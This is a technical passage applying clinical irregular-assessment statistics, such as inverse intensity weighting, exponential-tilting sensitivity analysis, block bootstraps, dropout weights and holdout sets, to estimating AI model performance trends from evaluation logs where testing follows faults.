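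If teams respond differently to faults, a pooled ratio biases the weighted averages, as the single ratio for the whole year did in the four-quarter example. For example, if two endpoints both average 78%, one team might test seven times as often during faults while the other doesn't change its testing rate. With a pooled ratio of 4, the weighted averages are 76.7% and 79.5%, so the endpoint tested more often during faults looks nearly three points worse.

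Giving each endpoint a fixed multiplier is a safer solution than giving each its own baseline over calendar time. A fixed multiplier allows some endpoints to have more tests than others but keeps the comparison between them. Separate baselines put each endpoint in a comparison group by itself, so every factor in the partial likelihood is 1 again.

Successive versions raise a similar difficulty if each replaces the last, because only one is in service at a time. The analyst can compare versions at the same age, for example versions 2 and 3 in their second weeks. This assumes that testing follows the same pattern after each release.

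Task families, such as coding and mathematics, can also serve as units if the team reruns each one after its own bad results. If every run includes all the families, they share the same test dates, so there are no differences in timing to compare.

A large fleet can pose the same estimation problem as a single model. If one fault triggers complaints about all 100 deployments at once, and they recover together, each factor of the partial likelihood is 1/100 for every γ, so the partial likelihood can't be used to estimate γ. The analyst then has to compare periods, as with one model.

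### Standard errors from one unit or a few

The usual robust standard error treats each unit as one independent piece of evidence. It totals each unit's contributions to the weighted trend equation, squares the totals and combines them. The fitted trend is the value that makes these totals sum to zero. With one unit there is only one total, so it must be zero, and the standard error is zero too, however noisy the log is.

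The bootstrap fails for the same reason. With only one model to draw from, every sample is a copy of the original, so the estimates never vary.

A handful of units is better than one, but the intervals are still too narrow. If the units are equally large, their averages follow a normal distribution and the analyst uses the uncorrected robust standard error, a 95% interval will contain the truth only about 60% of the time with two units and 85% with five. Corrections for small samples exist, and Pullenayegum used one in her thinned analyses of the 59 premature babies. Stefan and Pullenayegum call even 200 patients a relatively small sample. In their hardest simulated setting, where most patients dropped out for reasons related to their health, 95% intervals contained the truth 69% of the time with the naive standard errors and 78% with the bootstrap. These rates were low partly because the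 estimates were also biased.

With a single model, the evidence has to come from repetition over time. Lin, Truong and Fine (2013), in *Robust analysis of semiparametric renewal process models*, study when this is enough for one long sequence of events, such as the firings of a nerve cell. If the recorded variables account for all the dependence among the gaps between events, the analyst can treat the gaps as separate observations and use the standard formula. Otherwise, the method needs the dependence to fade until distant parts of the sequence are nearly independent, and the standard errors have to allow for the dependence between neighbouring gaps.

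The nine-gap log does not meet this requirement. All four short gaps come from one fault, which one engineer may have handled. The interval of 1.5 to 21 is calculated as if they were four separate decisions to test quickly, when there may have been only one.

Lin, Truong and Fine used a block bootstrap. For an evaluation log, the analyst would cut the period into blocks of consecutive weeks, draw blocks with replacement until the new series is as long as the original, and repeat the whole analysis on each new series. Each block should be long enough to hold a whole fault and the testing that followed it. To estimate a trend, the analyst also has to record each block's original dates, because shuffling the blocks would otherwise destroy the trend.

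Cutting the 40-day log into four ten-day blocks puts all the bad scores in one block. About 32% of the resampled logs would not include that block, so we could not use them to estimate how testers respond to a bad score.

More tests help little if there are few faults. In the running example with two-week faults, 100 weeks contain about five of them. Their number and length vary by chance, so the model's true average over 100 weeks typically differs from its long-run average by 1.1 points, and even continuous, noiseless testing would not remove this difference. Halving it would take 400 weeks. Treating all 160 tests as independent gives a standard error of 0.19 points, which leaves out this variation. Someone who cares only about those 100 weeks can ignore the variation, but would still have only about five faults to learn from when estimating how the testers react.

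Few models stay in service long enough for many faults to occur. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months for shifts in the probabilities a model assigns to its next word. They found 36 likely changes in about 31 endpoint-years at six of the providers, a little over one per endpoint per year. Some of these may have been harmless. At that rate, ten changes would take almost nine years at one endpoint but about a month across 100, if the endpoints changed independently.

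### Tasks and endpoints that fail together

An evaluation with 500 tasks adds 500 graded answers to the log but only one test date. Ten such evaluations provide 5,000 answers but only nine gaps between test dates from which to estimate the weights.

The answers within one test are not independent evidence about the trend either, because they all depend on the model's condition that day and the machines that ran the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that one benchmark score rose six points when the company relaxed limits on memory and processing power. The company also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, though it did not measure this. It suggests running evaluations at several times and on several days.

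Suppose such conditions shift a whole run's score by about 2 points either way. A 500-task run has a standard error of 1.8 points from the tasks alone and 2.7 points with the shift included. With 5,000 tasks, the standard error including the shift would still be 2.1 points. Repeating the same tasks also makes a score look more precise than it is. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing evaluations, cites Miller's finding that standard errors that account for repeated answers to the same question can be more than three times the naive ones.

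Endpoints on the same server have the same weakness as tasks in the same run. *Wild bootstrap for counting process-based statistics* notes that one of its assumptions fails when an unrecorded cause affects the event rates of several individuals at once. A server fault is such a cause if it lowers the scores of every endpoint there and prompts testers to check them all.

Suppose 100 endpoints run on four servers, 25 on each, and the correlation between the average scores of two endpoints on the same server is 0.5. The 100 endpoints then give about as much information about the fleet's average as eight independent endpoints. The analyst should then resample whole servers, but with only four servers the intervals are again too narrow. Block resampling over time, with all the endpoints kept together in each block, avoids this problem if the log covers enough separate faults.

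## What if testers react to a problem the log does not show?

Every estimate so far, whether from a fleet or a single model, relies on the assumption of assessment at random (AAR). That assumption can fail when testers act on a hunch they did not record. In that case, analysts can choose a range of plausible strengths for the unrecorded reaction and recompute the trend for each one.

### Why the log cannot settle the question

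AAR is an assumption about the unobserved scores that untested deployments would have received. The log would fit equally well with a claim that untested deployments would have scored 5 points higher than tested deployments with the same record. Running ten times as many tests would describe the tested group more precisely but provide no more information about the untested group.

Those unseen scores make up almost all of what the analyst wants to know. When time is continuous, the chance that testers test a given deployment at one exact instant is zero, so Smith and colleagues write the average score at each instant entirely in terms of the untested distribution. The logged scores contribute only through the analyst's assumptions about how the tested and untested distributions are related.

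### Tilting the tested scores

Smith and colleagues relate them by a method called exponential tilting. For each moment *t* and each recorded past, they assume that

distribution of *Y*(*t*) with no test = distribution of *Y*(*t*) with a test × exp(α*y*) / *c*.

Here *y* is a possible score and *c* is the average of exp(α*Y*(*t*)) over the tested scores, which makes the new probabilities add up to one. The analyst chooses the sensitivity parameter α rather than estimating it. Setting α to 0 gives AAR, which the published version of the Smith and colleagues article calls "explainable assessment". A positive α shifts the untested distribution towards higher scores, as we would expect if testers react to faults, while a negative α shifts it towards lower scores, which could happen if the service is so broken that testers cannot run the evaluation.

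The arithmetic is simplest when each test is a single task that the model passes or fails. Suppose 60% of tasks pass at tested moments with a certain past. Tilting multiplies the passes by exp(α) and leaves the failures alone, so the implied pass rate at otherwise similar untested moments is

0.6 exp(α) / (0.6 exp(α) + 0.4).

The inverse intensity weight changes too. It becomes exp(α*y*) / {*c* λ(*t* | past)}, which is the ordinary weight multiplied by exp(α*y*)/*c*.

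| α | Implied pass rate when untested | Multiplier for a pass | Multiplier for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 1.19 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 80% | 1.34 | 0.49 |

With tilting, a test's weight therefore depends on its own result as well as on the record before it.

Smith and colleagues interpret α by comparing two units with the same recorded past whose current scores differ by one. The lower-scoring unit has exp(α) times the test intensity of the other. With α = 0.5, a test is 1.65 times as likely at a moment when the model would fail the task as at a moment when it would pass. With α = 1, it is 2.7 times as likely.

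By this measure, even a strong reaction to faults can look weak. In the running example, testers run seven times as many tests when the model is faulty, but α is only 0.36 on the pass-or-fail scale. This is because a single failed task is poor evidence of a fault when the model fails a fifth of its tasks even in its normal state. If the testers ran evaluations only during faults, α would reach 0.86, the highest value possible in this example. Tilting by 0.86 would correct the logged pass rate from 60% to the true 78%, even though the log would contain no tests from normal periods. The correction would depend entirely on the analyst's choice of α, and the log would be equally consistent with an α of 0 or 2.

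Most logs record a score for a whole run instead of a single answer, so α depends on the units of the score. If testers run tests seven times as often after a 20-point drop, α is about 0.097 per point, or 0.97 per 10 points.

In the earlier fleet with an imperfect complaint flag, testers noticed every fault, but the log recorded only the flag. The true average was 78%. The table shows the estimated average under several assumptions about how strongly testers react to a fault when the flag is the same.

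| Assumed test rate when faulty, relative to normal | α per 10 points | Estimated average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (AAR) | 0 | 75.2% |
| 3 | 0.55 | 77.1% |
| 7 | 0.97 | 78.0% |
| 14 | 1.32 | 78.6% |

Using the correct ratio recovers the truth exactly, but the analyst cannot identify that ratio from the log and so can honestly report only a range. In this fleet, assuming twice the true ratio causes an error of 0.6 points, while assuming no hidden reaction causes an error of 2.8 points.

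### From α to a trend

Smith and colleagues estimate the trend for a given value of α by fitting two models to the recorded data. The first is the usual model of test intensity. The second predicts the distribution of scores at tested moments from the recorded past, such as the last score and the time since it. They tilt this distribution by α to predict each unit's average score at every moment, tested or not. At each actual test, they multiply the gap between the real score and the prediction by the tilted weight, and they use these weighted gaps to correct the trend. They call the result an augmented inverse intensity weighted estimator.

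The analyst fits both models once and reuses them for every α. How well they fit therefore can't help in choosing α.

*SensIAT* (Redd, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents an R package that does these calculations, but it would need some adapting for evaluation logs. The value of any changing variable in its models must already be known at the previous assessment, so an analyst could not enter a complaint that arrived between two tests. Unless the analyst wrote new code, α would have to represent the testers' reaction to complaints as well as to hunches.

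### An asthma trial whose result depended on α

The trial gave 301 people with uncontrolled asthma either access to a web portal for communicating with their clinicians, with training in how to use it, or the same plus home visits from community health workers. The outcome was a symptom score from 0 to 6, where higher is worse, so a positive α here means that people were in worse health at the times when nobody assessed them.

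α would be negative if assessments were late because participants felt well and ignored requests, and positive if they were late because participants were too ill to reply. The recorded data gave little indication of the sign. For each extra point on the previous score, the assessment rate fell by about 2% in the home-visit group and rose by about 4% in the other group, and neither change was clearly different from zero.

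To limit the range of α, Smith and colleagues asked a clinician which average scores would be hard to believe, and the clinician chose 3.0 or more and 1.2 or less for either group at any time. The estimated average rose past 3.0 when α was above 0.49 in the home-visit group or above 0.20 in the portal-only group. The final ranges were −0.6 to 0.49 for the home-visit group and −0.6 to 0.20 for the portal-only group.

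The table gives the estimated effect of home visits on the symptom score at six months, with 95% confidence intervals. Negative numbers favour home visits.

| α with home visits | Portal-only α = −0.2 | Portal-only α = 0 | Portal-only α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.23 (−0.19 to 0.65) | −0.10 (−0.58 to 0.37) | −0.44 (−1.01 to 0.14) |
| 0 | −0.06 (−0.47 to 0.35) | −0.39 (−0.84 to 0.06) | −0.73 (−1.31 to −0.14) |
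| −0.2 | −0.30 (−0.71 to 0.10) | −0.63 (−1.09 to −0.17) | −0.97 (−1.57 to −0.37) |

Under AAR, the estimate is −0.39 and the interval just includes zero, so the trial does not establish a benefit. A fairly mild reaction that the study never recorded would be enough to change that conclusion. If people in the home-visit group whose asthma was one point worse were 22% more likely to be assessed than others with the same record (α = −0.2), and nothing similar happened in the portal-only group, the estimate would be −0.63 and the interval would exclude zero.

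Over the full plausible ranges, the six-month estimate runs from −1.2 to 1.2, and the smallest change that matters clinically is 0.5. At 12 months, the estimate was 0.02 under AAR. It rose to 0.46, which made home visits look harmful, when α was 0.2 with home visits and −0.2 without. Smith and colleagues doubted that the two groups could differ enough for there to be a clear effect at 12 months.

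When α is the same in both groups, the six-month estimate changes little. It is −0.30, −0.39 and −0.44 for α values of −0.2, 0 and 0.2. The hidden reaction shifts both groups' averages in the same direction, so most of the shift cancels when one average is subtracted from the other.

Gao and colleagues extended the method to yes-or-no outcomes, which makes it usable for single tasks, and found the same pattern. They reanalysed the trial using whether each person's asthma was adequately controlled, meaning a score below 1.5. Home visits had no clear effect when the groups had equal α values, but had a clear benefit when α was more than 0.8 higher in the home-visit group.

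In their simulations, an analysis that wrongly assumed AAR could give misleading results. When the true α was 0.8 in the treated group and 0 in the control group, its 95% confidence intervals for the effect at 12 months contained the true effect only 27% of the time. When α was 0.4 in both groups, they contained it 95% of the time.

Gao and colleagues also proved that for outcomes with limits, such as a pass rate, the estimated average never falls as α rises. The range of averages an expert finds believable therefore corresponds to a single interval of α values. The ends of this interval are estimates and can be very uncertain. For one of the two asthma groups, the interval for the yes-or-no outcome was −0.10 to 0.53, and the 95% confidence set around it was −1.25 to 1.76.

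### Early visits to a dermatomyositis clinic

Smith and colleagues apply the same tilt to every assessment. Garrett and colleagues could be more selective, because doctors at the Toronto clinic for juvenile dermatomyositis usually noted when each child should come back. If every family had kept to those dates, AAR would have held, because the doctor sets the interval at the end of one visit and the child's condition at the next visit cannot influence it.

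The researchers extracted the recommended intervals between visits from doctors' notes and letters for the 149 patients. Recommendations were missing for 426 of the 2,912 visits, sometimes because the next date depended on a scan or a family decision. The available recommendations explained 78% of the variability in visit timing. Accounting for them reduced the typical deviation in the gap between visits from 1.38 months to 0.30. When a doctor asked for a visit in a month, half of the families came between 2.4 days early and 11.4 days late.

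The researchers then sorted 2,345 visits by how closely they matched the plan. They counted a visit as early if it came more than two weeks before the recommended date, and as late if the gap was more than one and a half times the recommended gap. About 77% were on time, 11% were early and 12% were late. They set α to 0 for on-time visits, reasoning that a visit a few days off schedule probably reflects a busy clinic or a busy family. They applied the tilt only to early and late visits, with a separate α for each group.

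A paediatric rheumatologist helped choose a range for the early visits. The doctor estimated how likely a child with no appointment would be to come in during the next two weeks, given how much the child's disease score, which runs from 0 to 12, had risen since the last visit. The estimate was close to zero with no rise, climbed steeply for rises of 2 to 5 points, and then levelled off somewhere between 60% and 99%.

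A tilt proportional to the score would not produce that shape, so Garrett and colleagues used an S-shaped function of the rise in the score, centred on 3 points. The doctor's answers then corresponded to α values of 4 to 7. These values are much larger than those in the asthma trial because α now covers the whole step from no flare to a severe one. A child with a severe flare is about 55 times as likely to come in early as one with the same record and no flare if α is 4, and roughly 1,100 times as likely if α is 7.

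The researchers summarised each estimated disease course by the area under its curve, where a larger area means more disease over time.

| Analysis | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| No weights | 19.9 |
| Inverse intensity weights, assuming AAR | 19.2 |
| Early visits signal worsening, α = 4 to 7 | 17.2 to 16.9 |

The ordinary weights lowered the estimated burden of disease by 0.7. The assumption about unrecorded flares lowered it by a further 2.0 to 2.3, about three times as much. Only one visit in nine was early, and the recommended dates explained most of the timing, so an analyst could easily have judged AAR to be close enough to true. Raising α for the late visits from 0 to 7 changed the area by only about 0.2.

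If the rheumatologist was right about why families come early, the ordinary weights were wrong by 2 points. These figures do not prove that, because nobody knows the true area. The result also depends on how the researchers distinguished early visits from those on time, which they admit involved judgement.

### A selection function and balancing weights

Yiu and Su put the hidden reaction directly into the model of visit times. In their study of psoriatic arthritis, the visit intensity is

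λ₀(*t*) exp{γ′*Z*(*t*) + φ log(*Y*(*t*) + 1)},

where *Y*(*t*) is the current number of painful or swollen joints and φ is the sensitivity parameter. Setting φ to 0 gives AAR. With φ = 0.5, a patient with nine such joints is about three times as likely to visit as a patient with none and the same record. With φ = 1, the patient is ten times as likely.

For each φ, the analyst re-estimates γ, counting each visit in proportion to exp{−φ log(*Y*(*t*) + 1)} so that visits by sicker patients count for less, and then multiplies the weights by the same factor. Standard Cox regression software can do this. φ is a coefficient in the same formula as γ, so the analyst can compare the assumed hidden reaction with the reactions visible in the data.

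Yiu and Su also offer another way to calculate the part of the weight that depends on the record. Their balancing weights make the weighted visits match the whole group of patients on chosen recorded variables. In the fleet with the complaint flag, 12.5% of deployments have the flag on at any moment, so tests with the flag on would have to make up 12.5% of the total weight. Ordinary weights come close to this match when the intensity model is right and the log is long, but they can miss it badly in a small sample.

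In simulations with 200 patients whose visits depended heavily on time-varying recorded variables, ordinary weights gave less accurate estimates of the slope over time than no weights, even with the correct visit model and the true φ. Balancing weights did consistently better. But they cannot replace the sensitivity analysis, because they balance only recorded variables.

In the arthritis data, Yiu and Su compared 414 patients by whether they had started biologics, a class of drugs for the disease. The two kinds of weights gave almost identical results. At φ = 0, the patients on biologics had fewer affected joints in roughly the second to fifth years, much as in the unweighted analysis. The estimated difference grew at φ = 0.5 and again at φ = 1, where it became statistically significant in the first, fourth and fifth years. As in the dermatomyositis clinic, the assumption about unrecorded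 reasons for visiting changed the estimates more than weighting for the recorded reasons did.

### Planned test dates in an evaluation log

The equivalent of a doctor's recommended interval is the planned date of the next test, written down when the current test ends. A team might plan the next test for seven days after a good score and one day after a bad one. The plan would then account for the team's reaction to recorded scores, so a test on its planned date would need no tilt. A test run on day three of a seven-day gap would be early, and the analyst could apply α to it and other early tests.

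This works only if the log keeps the original scheduled date. If an engineer becomes suspicious on day two and moves the test to an earlier date, overwriting the old entry, the early test will look as if it ran on schedule.

Late tests may deserve more attention than late visits did at the clinic, where families came late for many reasons unrelated to health. An automated evaluation often runs late because the service is timing out or returning errors, so lateness may be a sign of trouble. Late tests would then need their own α, probably negative, because the model would have scored worse at the moments when the run failed.

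### Choosing a plausible α

The most direct approach, suggested by the rheumatologist's interview, is to question the people who run the tests. An analyst could describe two deployments with identical logs, one of which has just lost 20 points, and ask how much more likely the team would be to run an unplanned test on that one today. If the answers range from 3 to 10 times, α is between 0.55 and 1.15 per 10 points, and the average for the fleet with the complaint flag is between 77.1% and 78.3%. The logs must be identical because α covers only the reaction that the record doesn't explain. If testers included their response to complaints in their answers, the correction would be too large.

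People may misremember how they behaved, so the testers' recorded reactions are a useful comparison. Yiu and Su recommend anchoring the sensitivity parameter to such observed information. For instance, an analyst might assume that the hidden reaction to a 20-point drop is no stronger than the recorded reaction to a low last score. That limit can be too tight. In the earlier example with one-day faults, the recorded reaction was only a factor of 1.7, while the real one was a factor of seven.

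Limits on believable averages, which Smith and colleagues used for the asthma trial, are less helpful when the analyst wants to estimate the average itself. If an engineer says the fleet's average must be between 75% and 79%, and the analyst discards every α that gives an average outside that range, the remaining estimates will fall within it because of the engineer's judgment. This was less of a problem in the asthma trial because the clinician gave limits for each group's average, while the researchers wanted to estimate the difference between groups.

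A trend is also a difference, between two periods, so its estimate depends heavily on whether testers' reaction to the unlogged problem changed between them. In the earlier four-quarter example, a steady model appeared to decline because the test rate during faults rose from the normal rate to seven times that rate. Suppose the log holds only dates and scores, and the faults are too short for the last score to explain the testing. The table shows the estimated change from the first quarter to the last, in points, for different assumed test rates during faults.

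| Assumed rate in the last quarter | First quarter: same as normal | First quarter: 4 times | First quarter: 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as normal | −6.8 | −8.2 | −8.4 |
| 4 times | −1.3 | −2.7 | −2.9 |
| 7 times | 0.0 | −1.5 | −1.7 |

An analyst who used one α for the whole year would see only the diagonal, where the estimates are −6.8, −2.7 and −1.7. Any other single value would also show a decline, so the analyst might conclude that the decline was robust when the model had not changed. The true answer appears only in the corner where the testers' reaction is allowed to grow. The analyst therefore needs to consider the testers' reaction in each quarter separately, and to find out whether anything during the year, such as a new alert system or cheaper runs, would have made the team quicker to test on a hunch.

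## What if a bad result leads to a fix, a withdrawal or no more tests?

People who see a bad score often do more than run another test. They may fix the fault, as Anthropic did after each of its investigations, withdraw the model, or stop testing it. The scores that would have followed are then missing from the log, and an analyst has to decide whether the trend should account for them.

### The model as run and the model left alone

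In the running example, the model is faulty 10% of the time and the average is 78%. Suppose normal spells last 18 weeks on average and engineers, alerted by the tests, fix each fault after two weeks, which gives the faulty share of 2/20. Suppose also that without tests or repairs, a fault would last eight weeks before clearing by itself. The faulty share would then be 8/26, or 31%, and the average would be 73.8%.

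The first average describes the service users got, and the second describes what they would have got from the same model with nobody looking after it. The monitoring accounts for the difference of 4.2 points, so a company deciding whether its monitoring is worth the cost needs both averages. A company that plans to run the model without a monitoring team needs the second.

Inverse intensity weighting estimates only the average with repairs. Each 20-week cycle has 18 tests from normal weeks and 14 from faulty ones, and weights of 1 and 1/7 give 78%. Without repairs, each fault would last eight weeks instead of two, so tests from faulty weeks would need four times the weight, or 4/7, to give the correct average of 73.8%. The analyst can't work out that factor of four from the test intensity, because it depends on how long faults would last if nobody repaired them.

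The two averages can also have different trends.

| | Normal spell | Fault with repairs | Average as run | Average without repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 18 weeks | 2 weeks | 78% | 73.8% |
| Second year, faster repairs | 18 weeks | 1 week | 78.9% | 73.8% |
| Second year, faster repairs and a more fragile model | 9 weeks | 1 week | 78% | 70.6% |

If the second year matched the last row, a perfectly weighted log would show no change even though the model was breaking down twice as often.

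### A causal model of the repairs

An analyst can sometimes estimate the missing factor if the log records how each fault ended. Suppose that over 400 weeks there were 20 faults, lasting 40 weeks in total, and five of them cleared before anyone repaired them. Faults clear by themselves at a rate of 5/40 a week, so an unrepaired fault would last eight weeks on average. With only five recoveries, the 95% interval for that average duration runs from about 3 to 25 weeks, and the average without repairs could be from 68% to 77%.

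This calculation assumes that, without repair, the faults engineers fixed would have cleared at the same rate as the others. If engineers fix the worst faults first, and those faults would have lasted longest, the 73.8% estimate is too high.

Pirondini, Diaz-Ordaz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of longitudinal treatment strategies*, study a more general version of the problem. They examine when to put intensive care patients on a ventilator, using hospital records in which staff measure sicker patients more often. Ventilation corresponds to the fix, and one strategy they consider is never ventilating. Their methods require that, among patients with the same history, the decision to treat is unrelated to how each patient would have fared under the strategy. That history must include both the timing and the results of measurements. In their simulations, leaving out the timing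 could bias the estimated effect of treatment.

The time since the last test also matters for repairs. Two deployments may both have scored 80% on their last test, one this morning and the other three weeks ago. The second is more likely to have developed a fault since its test, and engineers may treat it differently.

A log may contain few deployments that were neither tested nor repaired, which makes it hard to estimate how a model would perform without either. Liu, Shahn and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient estimation of optimal regimes under a no direct effect assumption*, assume that a test affects a patient's outcome only through the treatment chosen on its result. If that holds for AI models, a deployment that was tested but not repaired can stand in for one that was neither tested nor repaired. *Causal Inference via Electronic Health Records in the National Clinical Cohort Collaborative*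 recommends estimators based on this assumption when too few records match the monitoring schedule of interest. The assumption seems more plausible for AI evaluations than for invasive medical tests, since running tasks doesn't normally change the model. It would fail if the test traffic slowed the service down.

### Periods without repairs

A causal model can't help much if engineers repair every fault as soon as a test finds it, because the log then has no examples of known faults left unrepaired. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, describe the same problem in hospitals. They want to know how well a model predicts which patients will return to hospital if nobody intervenes, but hospitals often intervene whenever a risk score passes a fixed threshold. High-risk patients then have zero chance of going without the intervention,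 so weighting by the inverse of that chance is impossible.

One solution they discuss is to pause the intervention, but for an AI model the pause would have to be long. If faults start and clear at constant rates, the running example's average over a four-week pause would be 76.8%, because faults would have little time to accumulate. Repairs add 4.2 points to the average, and the pause would reveal only 1.2 of them.

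The other solution is to randomise. Chen and colleagues use a trial of 1,518 patients, some of whom got a check-in call after leaving hospital. The patients without calls give an unbiased measure of the model's accuracy, but using them alone wastes the rest of the data. The researchers therefore include the patients who got calls, reweighted to resemble those who didn't. The weights are based on estimates of each patient's risk without a call and of the call's effect. When the researchers tested whether a new prediction model was better than the hospital's existing index, their method needed 200 patients for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement, compared with over 1,000 for the standard method.

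That comparison assumes that the new model really was better. Their simulations are stronger evidence because the true accuracy was known. In the simulations, the reweighted estimates usually had smaller errors, although the advantage shrank when the estimates of risk and effect were poor.

A company could randomise repairs by keeping a hold-out set. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) describes the medical version, in which doctors don't see a model's risk scores for a random group of patients but can still offer them the same treatments. The AI equivalent would be to keep testing ten randomly chosen deployments out of the 100 but hide their results from the engineers. If the engineers had no other way of noticing the faults, those ten would average 73.8%. The average across all 100 would fall by only 0.4 points, but the users of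 those ten deployments would bear all the loss.

*Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) gives methods for choosing the size of a holdout set. It also covers an alternative, inferring the effects of interventions from a causal model, which can lead to smaller losses in simple settings but leads to larger losses in the long run in the paper's general setting.

AI developers have a gentler option. They can keep a copy of the faulty configuration running without users and test it. Those tests would show how badly the model scores and whether the fault clears by itself, unless the fault depends on live traffic. With either approach, a repair to a shared server could also change the deployments that engineers meant to leave unrepaired.

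### Monitoring something that repairs do not change

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes how well a model performs on its own from how well it appears to perform once people act on its output. Suppose a model predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days, and doctors book follow-up appointments for those at high risk. If the appointments work, fewer of these patients return, and correct warnings look like false alarms. Likewise, a test that leads to a quick repair can look like a false alarm, because the complaints that would have confirmed the fault never arrive.

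In their simulations of a sudden change in patients' risk, a monitor that ignored the appointments was the fastest to detect a change that affected everyone, partly because the appointments had already made the model look less accurate. In other settings it was among the slowest. Randomising the appointments sped up the detection of changes in the risk of patients with appointments but slowed it for patients without them, because it left fewer patients without one.

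*Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) avoids modelling the treatment decisions by comparing untreated patients' outcomes with their predicted risk, instead of tracking the model's overall accuracy. Treatment changes how many untreated patients there are at each level of predicted risk, but it doesn't change how often those patients have the outcome if doctors choose whom to treat using only the prediction and other recorded facts. The method also works if doctors use unrecorded facts, as long as the resulting bias stays constant over time.

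When doctors in these simulations followed the model closely, inverse weighting never detected the decline, because almost all patients with high predicted risk were treated. This happened even though the researchers used the true treatment probabilities to calculate the weights.

In the running example, a similar approach would be to track how often new faults begin during normal weeks. Repairs shorten faults but don't affect this rate, unless they also prevent later faults. The rate is one fault per 18 normal weeks in the first two rows of the table above and one per nine in the last, so tracking it would reveal that the model had become more fragile even though its average stayed at 78%. But at the original rate, 100 weeks contain only about five faults, so it could take years to see even a doubling clearly in one model's log.

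### Versions that nobody retests after launch

An analyst who builds a dataset from follow-up results will miss any version that testers checked only at launch. Zhang and colleagues showed how leaving out such units biases the estimated test rates, and ran simulations to find out when the bias is large. They based their simulated patients on a study of juvenile dermatomyositis and made the visit rate depend on the last disease score. For each setting, they generated 5,000 datasets and analysed each one with and without the patients who never came back.

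The bias shrank when visits were more frequent or follow-up was longer, because fewer patients then had no visits. Beyond a certain sample size, adding patients made no difference to the bias. A company that replaces its model every month therefore can't remove the bias by collecting data on more versions.

The direction of the bias was hard to predict. Leaving patients out lowered the estimated burden of disease when the average score changed over time, but raised it when the average stayed constant. When the average changed over time, leaving patients out caused bias even if visits were unrelated to their health.

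For example, suppose every deployment of an AI model passes 80% of tasks at launch and in its first quarter, then 70% in its second. Testers test each deployment at random moments, about once a quarter, regardless of the scores. About 13.5% of deployments have no test after launch, so their last score remains 80% throughout. If the analyst drops these deployments, that removes untested time that followed a score of 80%. In the second quarter, testers then appear to test 27% more often after a score of 80% than after one of 70%.

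The remedy is to keep such units in the intensity model. To do this, Zhang and colleagues advise recruiting patients at the onset of disease instead of at a later clinic visit. For AI models, this means listing versions from release records and starting each version's follow-up on its release date. Keeping these units in the model corrects the estimated test rates, but it can't supply scores for a kind of version that nobody would ever retest.

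### Models that leave the log because they scored badly

Units can also leave the log early. Suppose a company has 100 deployments, of which 80 always pass 80% of tasks and 20 always pass 60%, for an average of 76%. After one quarter, the company withdraws ten of the weaker deployments because of their scores. The remaining 90 average 77.8%, so the average rises by 1.8 points even though no deployment has improved.

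If testers run daily tests on the weaker deployments and weekly tests on the others, the raw log averages 70.7% in the second quarter. Inverse intensity weights raise this to 77.8%, the average for the deployments still in service. To recover 76%, the analyst also has to account for the withdrawals. Stefan and Pullenayegum do this by adding a second probability to the weight:

weight = 1 / {exp(γ′*Z*(*t*)) × P(not dropped out by *t*, given the past)}.

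The analyst estimates each deployment's probability of staying in service with a separate model, such as a logistic regression of dropout on earlier scores. In the example, each weaker deployment had a 50% chance of staying in service, so its tests get a weight of 2/7 instead of 1/7, and the average is 76%. If the company had withdrawn all 20 weaker deployments, no tests would be left to represent them.

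Either figure can be correct, depending on the question. Stefan and Pullenayegum distinguish dropout, after which the outcome still exists but nobody measures it, from a competing event such as death, after which there is no outcome to measure. For users, a withdrawal is a competing event, so 77.8% correctly describes the service still on offer. The 76% figure describes how the fleet would have performed if the company had withdrawn nothing.

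However, tests may stop while the model stays in service, for example because an outside tester gives up on it after poor results. Users still get the weaker model, so the analyst needs the dropout weights even to describe the service as it was run.

### How well dropout weights work

Stefan and Pullenayegum tested the combined weights on simulated patients, varying how many dropped out and how strongly dropout depended on the score. With the combined weights, the bias shrank towards zero as the number of patients rose from 200 to 2,000, while methods that ignored dropout stayed biased. The table shows results for 200 patients. The outcome is the area under the average score curve, and its true value was about 163.

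| Patients who dropped out | Link between score and dropout | Bias | Standard error | Bias, top 1% of weights capped | Standard error, top 1% capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Weakest | −0.19 | 2.8 | −0.60 | 1.8 |
| 60% | Middle | −1.3 | 8.4 | −3.0 | 3.6 |
| 80% | Strongest | −3.4 | 14 | −5.4 | 5.7 |

Capping the largest weights increased the bias but reduced the noise by more. In the last row, capping reduced the typical error, which includes both bias and noise, from about 14 to 8.

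The method needs correct models of both visits and dropout. But when the researchers deliberately used a somewhat wrong dropout model, using the combined weights still worked better than ignoring dropout.

*On Flexible Inverse Probability of Treatment and Intensity Weighting* reports less encouraging simulations, in which the researchers multiplied intensity weights by treatment and dropout weights to estimate a treatment's effect. Adding the dropout weights left some of the bias and made the estimates noisier in most settings. Stefan and Pullenayegum suspect this happened because dropout in those simulations did not depend on anything that changed over time, but neither team tested that explanation directly. Withdrawals prompted by recent scores do depend on something that changes, so they are closer to the simulations in which the weights worked well.

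Stefan and Pullenayegum also applied the method to the first stage of the STAR\*D depression trial, in which every patient took the antidepressant citalopram. Patients who responded poorly or had intolerable side effects could switch to another treatment, which counted as dropout. They could switch only at a visit, much as a company may withdraw a model only after a test.

This timing complicates the weights, because a patient who has dropped out has no chance of another visit. The researchers therefore leave dropout status out of the recorded past and infer it from the time since the last visit:

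P(still in the study) = *S* / (*S* + odds of dropout at the last visit),

where *S* is the probability of having had no visit since then if the patient were still in the study. For an AI model, suppose a bad score leads to withdrawal 20% of the time, which is odds of 0.25, and that testers otherwise test at random moments about once a day. Right after the bad score, the model has an 80% chance of still being in service. After two days without a test, *S* is 0.135 and the chance is down to 35%.

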